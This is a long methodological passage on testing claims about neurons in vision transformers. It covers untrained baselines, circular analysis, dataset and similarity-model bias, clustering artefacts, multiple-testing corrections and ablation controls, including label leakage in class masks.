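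A similar problem occurs with vision models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 and compared them with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. The average MonoSemanticity score hardly differed between the three, so a high average is poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. Klotz and colleagues note that the score wasn't designed to be averaged over a whole autoencoder, and an average can hide a small number of very coherent features.

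Two other scores passed the test. One measures how well a feature's active images match labels people gave them. The other measures whether the matching features switch on or off between two images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The second score dropped to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations.

Klotz and colleagues also found that an untrained autoencoder matches labels better as it gets larger, because more features produce more matches by chance. They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's. The same correction would help when comparing a ViT block's 3,072 hidden units with its 768 token coordinates.

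The untrained network can also supply the cut-off for single neurons that the MonoSemanticity score lacks. A tester can find the score that only 1% of untrained neurons exceed and count how many trained neurons exceed it. In a block of 3,072 neurons, about 31 would pass by chance. If 600 pass, roughly a fifth of the block is more coherent than the architecture and the images can explain. The tester can report that share for every block instead of showing the best examples.

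## Avoiding bias from images, similarity models and clustering algorithms

Controls can't correct a measurement that is biased towards finding clusters. Choosing and scoring neurons on the same images can create an apparent cluster, and so can using a collection full of dog images. Similarity models can give images a high score because they share colours, even when their meanings differ. Clustering algorithms return groups even from noise, and among tens of thousands of neurons, some will pass any test by chance.

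### Selecting and testing on the same images

Suppose a neuron's activations are pure noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 50 validation images per class, the neuron's 1,000 ImageNet class averages scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the highest will be about 0.46. If that class is collies, someone who calls this a collie neuron and then tests its preference for collies on the same images will get a p-value of about 0.001, even though its expected average on new collie images is 0.

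Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using the same data to select something and then analyse it. They read 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found circular analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to tell. They don't conclude that these papers' main claims are wrong, because the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

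The distortion can also be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select the spots in one visual region that responded differently to any two conditions, and split the data into training and test halves only after this selection. They could then identify both the kind of object and the judgement task from the activity in those spots with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

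Correcting the selection reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the task, and to about 75% for the kind of object. The first analysis had exaggerated one real effect and produced a false one. Splitting the data didn't prevent this because the split came after the selection. Likewise, a tester who uses all 50,000 images to pick a block's 100 most coherent neurons can't remove the bias by splitting the images afterwards.

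Circularity can also distort results for neurons that do respond to something. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by looking for more activity in A than in D, then compared A with B on the same data. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. Similarly, if a ViT neuron is selected for preferring collies to fire engines, and its responses to collies and border collies are then compared using the same collie images, it will tend to look more specific to collies than it is.

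One remedy is to set aside half of each class's images before looking at any results. The tester uses the first half to choose the neurons, the layer, the number of top images and the labels, then computes the final scores on the second half. A sharp drop in scores between the halves indicates circularity. With 25 images per half, the noise neuron would average about 0.65 for its best class in the first half and about 0 for that class in the second. The other remedy is to skip selection, score every neuron and correct for the number of tests.

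Splitting the images also helps when comparing a network before and after fine-tuning. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a study that finds no overall change in the activity of a population of neurons, then sorts the neurons by their initial activity and finds a significant difference between the groups. Noise makes some neurons' first measurements too low, and their next measurements tend to be higher even if nothing has changed. Neurons chosen for low coherence before fine-tuning will therefore tend to look more coherent afterwards. Choosing the neurons on one set of images and measuring the change on another avoids this.

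*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) discusses a different kind of circularity, in which a study presents existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that already contains the known facts. For class overlap in a ViT, the known facts include the similarity between the rows of the class matrix.

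### What the image set contains

ImageNet's 120 or so dog breeds make up about 12% of its images, which can make a neuron with a weak preference for dogs look like a specialised dog detector. Suppose a neuron's activations follow the same bell curve for every kind of image, except that the curve for dogs is shifted up by one standard deviation. A random dog picture then activates the neuron more than a random other picture only 76% of the time, but 16 or 17 of the neuron's top 20 images will be dogs.

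If the collection had only 250 dogs among its 50,000 images, about 2 of the top 20 would be dogs, and nobody would call this a dog neuron, even though the neuron is the same in both cases. The problem also appears in the earlier test, where only about 36% of the top 6,000 ImageNet images show dogs.

A tester can reduce this bias by drawing equal numbers of images from broad groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food, and ranking the images again. If the neuron's apparent concept changes, that concept depended on the original mix of images.

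Testing on too few images can also make a feature look more selective than it is. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* first scored learned features on 5,000 images from 100 classes, then repeated the test on 25,000 because the first set was too small. The score is 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of a feature's activation over the classes and H_max is the highest possible entropy. A feature that fires on one image in a thousand fires on only five images in the smaller set. Even if these come from five different classes, H is at most 1.61 and H_max is 4.61, so the score is at least 0.65. In the larger set, the feature fires on 25 images, and its score can be as low as 0.30 if they come from 25 classes. No feature scored above 0.5 in the larger test.

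No score can reveal a concept missing from the images. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a limited image collection can bias the concepts researchers infer, so SIEVE also tests those concepts on generated images.

The clearest evidence that conclusions can depend on the collection comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated single units in BERT's last layer, using four collections of sentences. In the collection from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia collection, they described dated historical events, and in a collection from novels, they showed characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear, simple concept for the unit.

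Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. This table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| the top of a unit's ranking | 25 | 80% |
| the top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% |
| a random draw | 29 | 14% |

Each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing sentences on similar topics close together, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the most extreme sentences come from a different neighbourhood in each.

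Two details limit what this means for ViTs. The units were coordinates of BERT's class token, so a ViT's hidden feed-forward units may behave differently. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between two collections. In the other 62%, every top sentence in one collection activated the unit more strongly than every top sentence in the other, so there was more reason to think the unit responds to the pattern in the collection with the stronger activations.

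Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For a ViT, these could be ImageNet, the species photographs of iNaturalist and a set of indoor and outdoor scenes. The tester should report what the top images in each dataset show and how strongly they activate the neuron. For example, a dog neuron's top images in the scene dataset might be kitchens. If they activate the neuron only a tenth as strongly as dogs do, the dataset may just lack dogs. If they activate it as strongly as dogs do, "dog" is the wrong label or only part of the right one.

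### The model that measures similarity

Pach and colleagues computed the MonoSemanticity score with both DINOv2 and a small CLIP model as the second network, so their results show how much this choice matters. The next table shows the average score of features that autoencoders as wide as the layer learned from a larger CLIP model. The baseline, which is the average score of the layer's original units, differs greatly between the two networks. The last two columns, which aren't in the paper, therefore show how far each average is from the baseline toward the maximum of 1.

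| Layer | DINOv2 score | CLIP score | DINOv2, share of the way to 1 | CLIP, share of the way to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 17 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Last | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Both networks rank the layers in nearly the same order, so comparing layers seems fairly safe, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the network. A score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv2, but with CLIP it is barely above the baseline of 0.48. Even after the adjustment, the features' scores are about two to four times as high with CLIP. This may be because the tested model and the small CLIP model learned from captioned images in the same way, so they may group images alike for reasons that have little to do with people's concepts. The arrangement of the two embedding spaces could also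 explain the gap, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Pach and colleagues compared the CLIP and DINOv2 scores with people's judgements, and neither network did clearly better. When two neurons' CLIP scores differed by less than 0.1, the CLIP scores matched people's judgements 55% of the time and the DINOv2 scores 53%. When the gap was between 0.4 and 0.5, both matched 93% of the time.

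None of this rules out colour or background as the source of a high score. Twenty pictures of blue water look similar to people too. Two trained networks can also agree because both are sensitive to colour. A low-level baseline is therefore a useful addition, and it takes four steps:

1. Shrink every image to, say, 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves little more than colour and rough layout.
2. For each of a neuron's top images, find the image with the most similar small version among those that activate the neuron only weakly.
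3. Compute the average similarity of the top images and of the matched images with the same network.
4. Repeat this with a second network that learned from different data and in a different way.

Suppose a neuron's top images show sharks, surfboards and sailing boats, and their average similarity is 0.25. If the matched images score 0.24, blue backgrounds explain nearly all of the apparent coherence, whereas a score of 0.05 means the neuron responds to something more specific than colour. Backgrounds need a separate check, because a small version of an image doesn't capture the difference between a lawn and a hedge. The tester can cover the objects and recompute the similarity. If it hardly changes, the backgrounds produced most of the score.

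### Groups that an algorithm finds in noise

K-means divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) demonstrates this with 100 points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud. With k set to 3, k-means splits them into three groups with clearly separate centres. Finding groups is therefore not evidence of structure, and the tester needs a way to judge their quality.

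The silhouette score, which SIEVE uses to choose the number of groups, measures how much closer each image is to its own group than to the nearest other group. It has no natural cut-off for deciding whether groups are real. If a neuron's images are spread evenly along a single dimension, such as brightness, and an algorithm cuts them into a dark half and a bright half, the average silhouette is 0.63. The neuron with 10 dogs and 10 trucks in the earlier example has two real groups, but its score of 0.78 isn't much higher.

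The gap statistic makes the comparison with structureless data explicit. If W_k is the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups, then

Gap(k) = average of log W_k over random reference sets − log W_k for the real data

The reference sets have the same number of points as the data, usually spread evenly over the same range. A large gap means that k groups fit the real data much better than they fit data without groups. The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, minus a margin for random variation between the reference sets.

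The table applies this to two sets of images on a line from 0 to 1. The first set is spread evenly. In the second, half the images lie between 0 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1.

| Number of groups | Gap, evenly spread | Gap, two tight groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.88 |

The rule picks one group for the first set and two for the second. The silhouette could not pick one group, because it needs at least two. However, image embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and fill only a small part of that space, so almost any images will look clustered next to evenly spread points. Sets of 20 random photographs from the same collection make a fairer reference for a neuron's 20 top images.

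In high dimensions, a flat boundary that separates groups of images is not in itself evidence for the grouping, though researchers sometimes present it that way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can always separate 100 points in a 100-dimensional space, even if they all come from the same distribution. With 20 images and 768 dimensions, a boundary exists for every possible division of the images, including a random one. The boundary supports the grouping only if it also classifies new images accurately.

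The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same items. It can measure, for example, whether grouping the classes by the neurons they use reproduces the superclasses that people defined. It starts by counting pairs. Let P be the number of all pairs, P₁ and P₂ the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, and B the number that both put together. Two unrelated groupings would share E = P₁P₂/P pairs on average, and the index is

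ARI = (B − E) / ((P₁ + P₂)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The adjustment for chance matters a lot when there are many small groups. The classes of CIFAR-100 form 4,950 pairs, 200 of them within a superclass. A random division of the classes into 20 groups of five agrees with the superclasses on about 92% of the pairs, because both keep most pairs apart, but its adjusted index is about 0. Such a division puts about 8.1 of the 200 related pairs together on average. If a grouping based on neurons, also with 20 groups of five, put 100 of them together, its adjusted index would be (100 − 8.1)/(200 − 8.1) = 0.48.

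The same index can measure stability. The tester groups a random 80% of the images again, compares the result with the original grouping on the shared images, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Varying the random starting points is also worthwhile. Chen and Witten note that k-means isn't guaranteed to find the best division, only one that small changes can't improve, so different starts can give different groups. An average index near 0 means that the groups are accidental. An index near 1 doesn't prove they are real, because the algorithm would cut the evenly spread images near the middle every time.

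Two-dimensional maps can also show groups that don't exist in the data. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP compress hundreds of dimensions into two by keeping each point's nearest neighbours close. They distort larger distances, and with some settings t-SNE splits pure noise into separate clusters. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used t-SNE to plot CLIP's output for CIFAR-10 photographs. They took the overlap between dogs, cats, horses and deer as a hint that CLIP stores these concepts in an overlapping way. But the overlap may only mean that the animals look alike, and a map of the final output can't show what individual neurons do.

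Bolukbasi and colleagues checked their map more carefully. After UMAP showed their four collections of sentences as separate clusters, they trained a linear classifier to tell the collections apart in the original space, and it did so with high accuracy. With 624,712 sentences in only 768 dimensions, that accuracy wasn't guaranteed. A tester should also map the same number of random points, with the same dimension and settings, to see how many clusters appear.

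### Why an ordinary test between found groups is invalid

If an algorithm divides images into groups, a significance test will nearly always find that the groups differ, because the algorithm separates images that differ. Suppose a neuron's activations on 100 images are noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm splits the images into those above and below 0. The averages of the two halves are about 0.8 and −0.8. With a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary test gives this difference of 1.6 a standard error of 0.2, so the difference is eight standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵.

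Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. They grouped one half of a simulated noise dataset, assigned each point in the other half to the group of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the second half. The p-values were still far too small. In the example above, new images with activations above 0 would join the upper group, and the difference would again be about 1.6.

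This is consistent with the earlier advice on circular analysis, because the new images are used differently in the two cases. If we use the first half of the images to identify neuron 500 as a collie neuron, the second half has no influence on that choice. If we use the first half to define two groups, each new image's own activations determine which group it joins, so the test data still shape the hypothesis. Assigning the new images by their class labels avoids this, because the labels don't depend on the activations.

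Gao and colleagues instead correct the p-value to account for the clustering. Their test considers all datasets that would produce the same two groups and computes the share with a difference at least as large as the observed one. To find these datasets, it moves the two groups closer together or farther apart along the line between their centres and checks at which distances the algorithm still returns the same groups. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. In one of their examples, the centres are 4.37 apart and the algorithm returns the same groups for any distance above 3.59. The test therefore compares 4.37 only with distances above 3.59, whereas an ordinary test compares it with all distances from zero upwards.

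A further extension covers the most likely case in a neuron study, where someone groups images by the activations of a whole layer and then looks for neurons that differ between the groups. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) explains that a t-test on each feature is then invalid for the same reason, and provides a corrected test for hierarchical and k-means clustering.

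These tests are hard to apply directly to a ViT because they assume normally distributed noise. The basic versions also assume that the noise has the same known variance in every feature and is independent between features. Feed-forward activations are mostly close to zero with occasional large values, and many neurons are correlated. According to *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022), an earlier method that combines data splitting with a corrected test needs many observations, but a neuron's top 20 images are a small sample.

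In most neuron studies, it is simpler to define the groups beforehand, for instance from WordNet, than to test for differences between groups found by clustering. If the clustering is essential, the tester can run the whole procedure, including the clustering, on an untrained network or on randomly drawn images, and compare the final statistics. The clustering then exaggerates the difference between groups in the control as well.

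### Testing 36,864 neurons at once

Scoring every neuron avoids selection but requires many tests. If none of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in a ViT-Base had any structure, about 1,843 would still pass a test at the 5% level. A paper could present many examples that are all false positives.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each neuron needs a p-value of at most 0.05/36,864, or about 0.0000014. With the permutation test used for class overlap, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by one more than the number of shuffles. Reaching the threshold would take at least 737,279 shuffles per neuron, or about 27 billion scores in total. Bonferroni also guards against even a single false positive, which is stricter than necessary for estimating roughly how many neurons in a layer are coherent.

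Controlling the false discovery rate is more practical. It limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with

threshold at rank i = (i/m) × q

where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false positives the tester accepts, such as 5%. It finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its threshold and accepts that neuron and all those ranked before it. The reasoning is that m tests without any real effect would produce about m × p false positives at a cut-off of p. If i neurons pass at that cut-off, the false share is at most about m × p/i, and keeping this below q gives the formula.

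Here is an example with ten neurons and q = 0.05. The last four have p-values above 0.1 and fail every test.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | No correction | False discovery rate | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | passes | passes | passes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | passes | passes | fails |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | passes | passes | fails |
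| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | passes | fails | fails |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | passes | fails | fails |

The third neuron passes although its p-value is slightly above its own threshold, because the fourth is within its threshold.

This procedure needs far fewer shuffles. With 9,999 per neuron, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. In a ViT-Base, neurons with this p-value pass if there are at least 74 of them, since 74/36,864 × 0.05 is just above 0.0001. If 3,000 neurons pass, up to about 150 of them are likely to be false positives, and the tester can't tell which. A single neuron shown as an example therefore still needs its own test on new images.

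The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Neurons in the same block are often correlated, so this assumption may not hold. A stricter version of the procedure allows any kind of dependence by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 here. Reporting both results shows whether the conclusion depends on the assumption.

Shuffling a neuron's activations across images tests only whether its top images are more alike than random ones, so a better p-value is the share of untrained neurons that score at least as high. Twenty untrained networks provide 61,440 neurons per block for this comparison. The tester should also compare the trained and untrained networks directly because, as Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ.

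They also warn against treating related measurements as independent. The 196 patches of a photograph aren't 196 separate images, so any shuffling should keep each photograph's patches together. All 36,864 neurons come from a single training run, so even a very small p-value for them only supports a conclusion about that one network. Testing a claim about ViTs in general requires several separately trained networks, with each counted as one observation.

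## Switching neurons off to see what they do

A neuron can respond to closely related images, have a fitting label and score far above any untrained neuron, yet have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose neuron X has an activation of 6 on a photograph of a collie, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score of every class. All 1,000 scores rise by 3, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Neuron Y has an activation of only 0.5, but each unit adds 4 to the collie score and nothing to the others. The collie score rises by 2, which multiplies the odds of "collie" by about 7. Ranking the neurons by activation would still put X above Y.

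A strongly active neuron can also make the answer less likely. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that activation reflects what a unit responds to but not how it affects the output. In every ResNet-50 layer they examined, the channels' estimated effects on the output were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were.

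The direct way to test what a neuron does is to change its activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and compare the answers with the originals. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and enhancement multiplies it, usually by two. If ablation doesn't change the answers, the neuron wasn't necessary for those images, though another neuron may have compensated for its loss.

### What to put in the neuron's place

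Zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose a hub neuron has an activation between 4.9 and 5.1 on every image. The neuron carries almost no information about any of them, but the later blocks have always received about five times its value vector. Setting the activation to zero removes that constant and may disrupt everything downstream. Replacing it with its average over many images changes almost nothing, which is the right result for a neuron that carries so little information. For a neuron that is inactive on most images, the average is close to zero, so it hardly matters which replacement is used.

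Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in convolutional networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. It is safest to try both methods and report any difference.

Ablation also changes the neurons that remain, because a Transformer normalises each token before every attention and feed-forward step. As a simplified example, suppose normalising means dividing by the token's length. The token (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 3, the token becomes (0, 1), so the untouched part grows from 0.8 to 1. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) limits this effect by never dividing by less than the full model did on the same image. The correction matters most when an ablation removes a large part of the network.

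### Removing and doubling one neuron per block

Wang and colleagues zeroed and doubled the neurons on the paths they had found, one neuron per block for each image. They did the same with the most active neuron in each block, and with neurons from an older method called influence pattern, which traces how changes in the input pass from neuron to neuron. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

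| Network | Most active, zeroed | Influence pattern, zeroed | Path search, zeroed | Most active, doubled | Influence pattern, doubled | Path search, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| Masked autoencoder B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

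In the three supervised networks, zeroing the most active neurons had almost no effect, as the example of neuron X suggests. Zeroing the path neurons caused a drop of 2.4 to 5.3 points. That is sizeable for 12 of 36,864 neurons, or 24 of 98,304 in ViT-L, so the search does find neurons that affect the answer.

The masked autoencoder lost 26.5 points, about eleven times as much as the supervised ViT-B/16 of the same size. Its answers may depend on far fewer neurons. Or some of the 12 neurons may have nearly the same activation for every image, so that zeroing them disrupts the network without removing anything specific to the image. Repeating the ablation by setting the neurons to their average activations instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations.

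These figures don't yet test whether the neurons group related images. A search that picked the same 12 vital neurons for every image would also produce a large drop, but those neurons couldn't separate related images from unrelated ones.

### How the true label enters the result

The path search looks for neurons that raise the probability of the image's correct label, so the tester has to supply that label. As printed, the formulas for the other two methods don't include the label, which makes the comparison uneven.

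This matters most for doubling, because accuracy can rise only if images the network had got wrong become right. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a collie a probability of 0.5 for "border collie" and 0.4 for "collie". Given the correct label, the search finds neurons that support "collie". Doubling them may well make "collie" the top answer, but the correction came from the label. If the search had used the network's own answer, it would have picked neurons that support "border collie", and doubling them would have left the mistake in place. The method behind the gains of 2 to 7 points therefore favours the right answer by construction.

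Zeroing is less affected by whether the search uses the true label or the network's own answer. It can lower accuracy only on images the network classifies correctly, and for those images the label and the answer are the same, so the search finds the same neurons.

A tester can avoid the problem by selecting neurons for the class the model predicts and counting how many predictions change. Melander and colleagues select neurons this way, measuring each unit's effect on the highest class score. Zhang also uses the model's decisions as the target, because training on labels rewards a method for correcting the model's mistakes.

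Another useful check is to give the search a wrong label, such as "fire engine" for a photo of a collie. If doubling the activations of the neurons it finds makes the network call the collie a fire engine, the search can find neurons that steer the network towards any class it is given. That wouldn't show that the network normally uses those neurons to recognise fire engines. Zhang found a similar effect when choosing pruned weights to restore. Restoring weights chosen by one kind of gradient score raised the rate at which the model predicted the target class for images of other classes by 60 to 88 percentage points, and Zhang didn't count this as a repair.

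### Keeping only the neurons of one class

Wang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping a few neurons and switching off some or all of the rest. For each ImageNet class, they ran their search on 40 of the 50 validation images and noted which neurons it selected most often in each block. They then tested the network on the other 10 images, keeping the class's top neurons and zeroing a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the others.

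Accuracy was 54.1% with five neurons kept per block and all others zeroed. Choosing the five by plain activation instead gave 53.2%. The paper concludes that most feed-forward neurons are redundant and only a small subset matters.

The gap of 0.9 points is small for a method that takes far more computation than reading off activations. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Both methods used the same images, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but the published figures don't allow one. Attribution seems to have little to do with what keeps the accuracy above 50%.

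A likely candidate is the label again. Each test image runs through the network with the mask of its own class, so a photograph of a collie meets a network in which only collie neurons work. In the extreme case, the neurons kept for each class would push every image towards that class. The pruned network would then score 100% without using anything in the picture. Holding out 10 images per class doesn't help, because the mask still reveals which class they belong to. (The random masks of 10% to 50% have the same flaw, but with more neurons left working it probably matters less.)

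Keeping the top five neurons per block worked better than keeping 10, 30 or 50, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. The leak could also explain this result. If lower-ranked neurons are less specific to the class, adding them would make the mask a weaker hint.

These masks can't be used to compress a classifier, because choosing the mask requires knowing the image's class. A single mask for all classes would have to combine 1,000 lists of five neurons per block. That is 5,000 entries for a block of 3,072 neurons, so the combined mask would keep much of the block unless many classes shared the same neurons.

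The control is to apply the mask of another class. A tester could run every collie photograph with the mask for fire engines and look at what the network answers:

| Most common answer for collies under the fire engine mask | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fire engine | The mask supplies the answer |
| Collie | The kept neurons aren't specific to a class, or the attention layers recognise collies without them |
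| Something else | The collie mask keeps information that the network needs for collies |

Applying the mask of a related class, such as border collies, to collie images tests whether the classes overlap. If the model classifies collies much more accurately with the border collie mask than with the fire engine mask, the related classes share neurons that matter. Two more baselines need little compute: one keeps five random neurons per block, and the other keeps none to show how well the attention layers do alone.

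Accuracy can also be measured without the leak by running each image through the masks of all the candidate classes and choosing the class that gets the highest probability under its own mask. For 1,000 images and 100 classes, this takes 100,000 runs, which is manageable. In a simpler design, Żukowska and colleagues merge the circuits of two classes and test whether the merged circuit can tell images of those classes apart. Since both kinds of image pass through the same circuit, the mask doesn't reveal which class an image belongs to.

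### The debate about selective units

Researchers were arguing about ablation and selective units before anyone applied these methods to ViTs. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and checked whether the most class-selective ones mattered most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the others. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

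*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* argued in reply that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. A unit's selectivity did predict how much accuracy fell for the class most affected by its removal.

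These examples are close to the evidence needed for the clustering claim, because removing one unit lowered accuracy on related classes together. But they come from a convolutional network, and reporting the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage. If removing a unit turned a random 5% of each class's images from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the worst-hit of the 365 classes would still lose six or seven points with 200 test images per class. This can't explain a drop of 23 or 50 points, but it could account for part of the finding that, for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points. Picking the worst class on half of the images and measuring its loss on the other half removes the bias.

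*Selectivity considered harmful* raises a deeper objection. Besides missing units that can substitute for each other, ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, only what happens when one disappears from a network that grew up with it. The study therefore changed the training, adding a term that rewards or penalises selectivity:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity index)

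A negative α discourages selective units. Training a ResNet-18 this way raised its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by over two percentage points. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

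*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes this as a sign that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That goes a little far, because the experiment shows that a network can manage without selective units, while a tester usually wants to know whether an ordinary network uses the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* also found that selectivity is important during the first epochs of training.

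### Damage to related classes in a ViT

Pochinkov and colleagues applied the class-by-class approach to a ViT. They removed the neurons ranked highest for one CIFAR-100 superclass until accuracy on that superclass had fallen by a target amount, then measured accuracy on the other 19.

Performance on related superclasses tended to drop together. Removing neurons for insects also affected other invertebrates, and the losses for fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles were correlated. Removing one superclass's neurons could hurt a second superclass more than the reverse. Part of this asymmetry could come from the experiment's design, because some superclasses need many more neurons removed than others to reach the same loss, and removing more neurons does more damage to all superclasses.

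With a target loss of 50%, the damage was fairly selective, but near 80% it spread much more widely. Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still carried a strong signal for the class. The ranking may also contribute, because the neurons most specific to a superclass are removed first, and reaching 80% means removing increasingly general ones.

The experiment has no comparison with random neurons, so its results could have another explanation. Any damage to a network is likely to blur fine distinctions before coarse ones. Telling a shark from a dolphin is harder than telling either from a bicycle, so removing random neurons might also make accuracy on fish and aquatic mammals fall together. The experiment removed about 12.5% of the neurons on average, which is enough for this to matter. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the units in a ViT-B/16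 with their averages, counting attention units as well as neurons, the network kept only 76% of its accuracy.

### A specificity score

These results can be turned into numbers that are comparable between networks. Before looking at any results, the tester lists which classes count as related to each target class, for example from WordNet. After removing the target's neurons, the tester computes the share of its original accuracy that each class has lost. A class that drops from 90% to 45% has lost 50%. From each loss, the tester subtracts the loss that the same class suffers when the same number of random neurons disappears from each block. Let T be the resulting loss for the target, R the average for related classes and U the average for unrelated ones. Two ratios then summarise the damage:

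specificity = (T − U) / T

sharing = (R − U) / (T − U)

Specificity is 1 if unrelated classes lose nothing and 0 if they lose as much as the target. Sharing is 0 if related classes lose no more than unrelated ones and 1 if they lose as much as the target. Three invented cases show why both are necessary:

| Case | T | R | U | Specificity | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons for each class | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0 |
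| Related classes share some neurons | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Damage to the whole network | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The clustering claim predicts the middle row. The bottom row has the highest sharing, but its specificity is so low that the sharing figure means little. Pochinkov and colleagues came close to a situation like this at the 80% target, so the score should be reported at several levels of target loss, such as 10%, 25% and 50%.

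The random control can change the conclusion. Suppose the raw losses are 50% for the target, 20% for related classes and 5% for unrelated ones, as in the middle row, but removing random neurons causes losses of 14%, 15% and 3%. Subtracting these leaves T, R and U at 36%, 5% and 2%. Specificity is still 0.94, but sharing drops from 0.33 to 0.09, because most of the related classes' loss also occurs when random neurons are removed.

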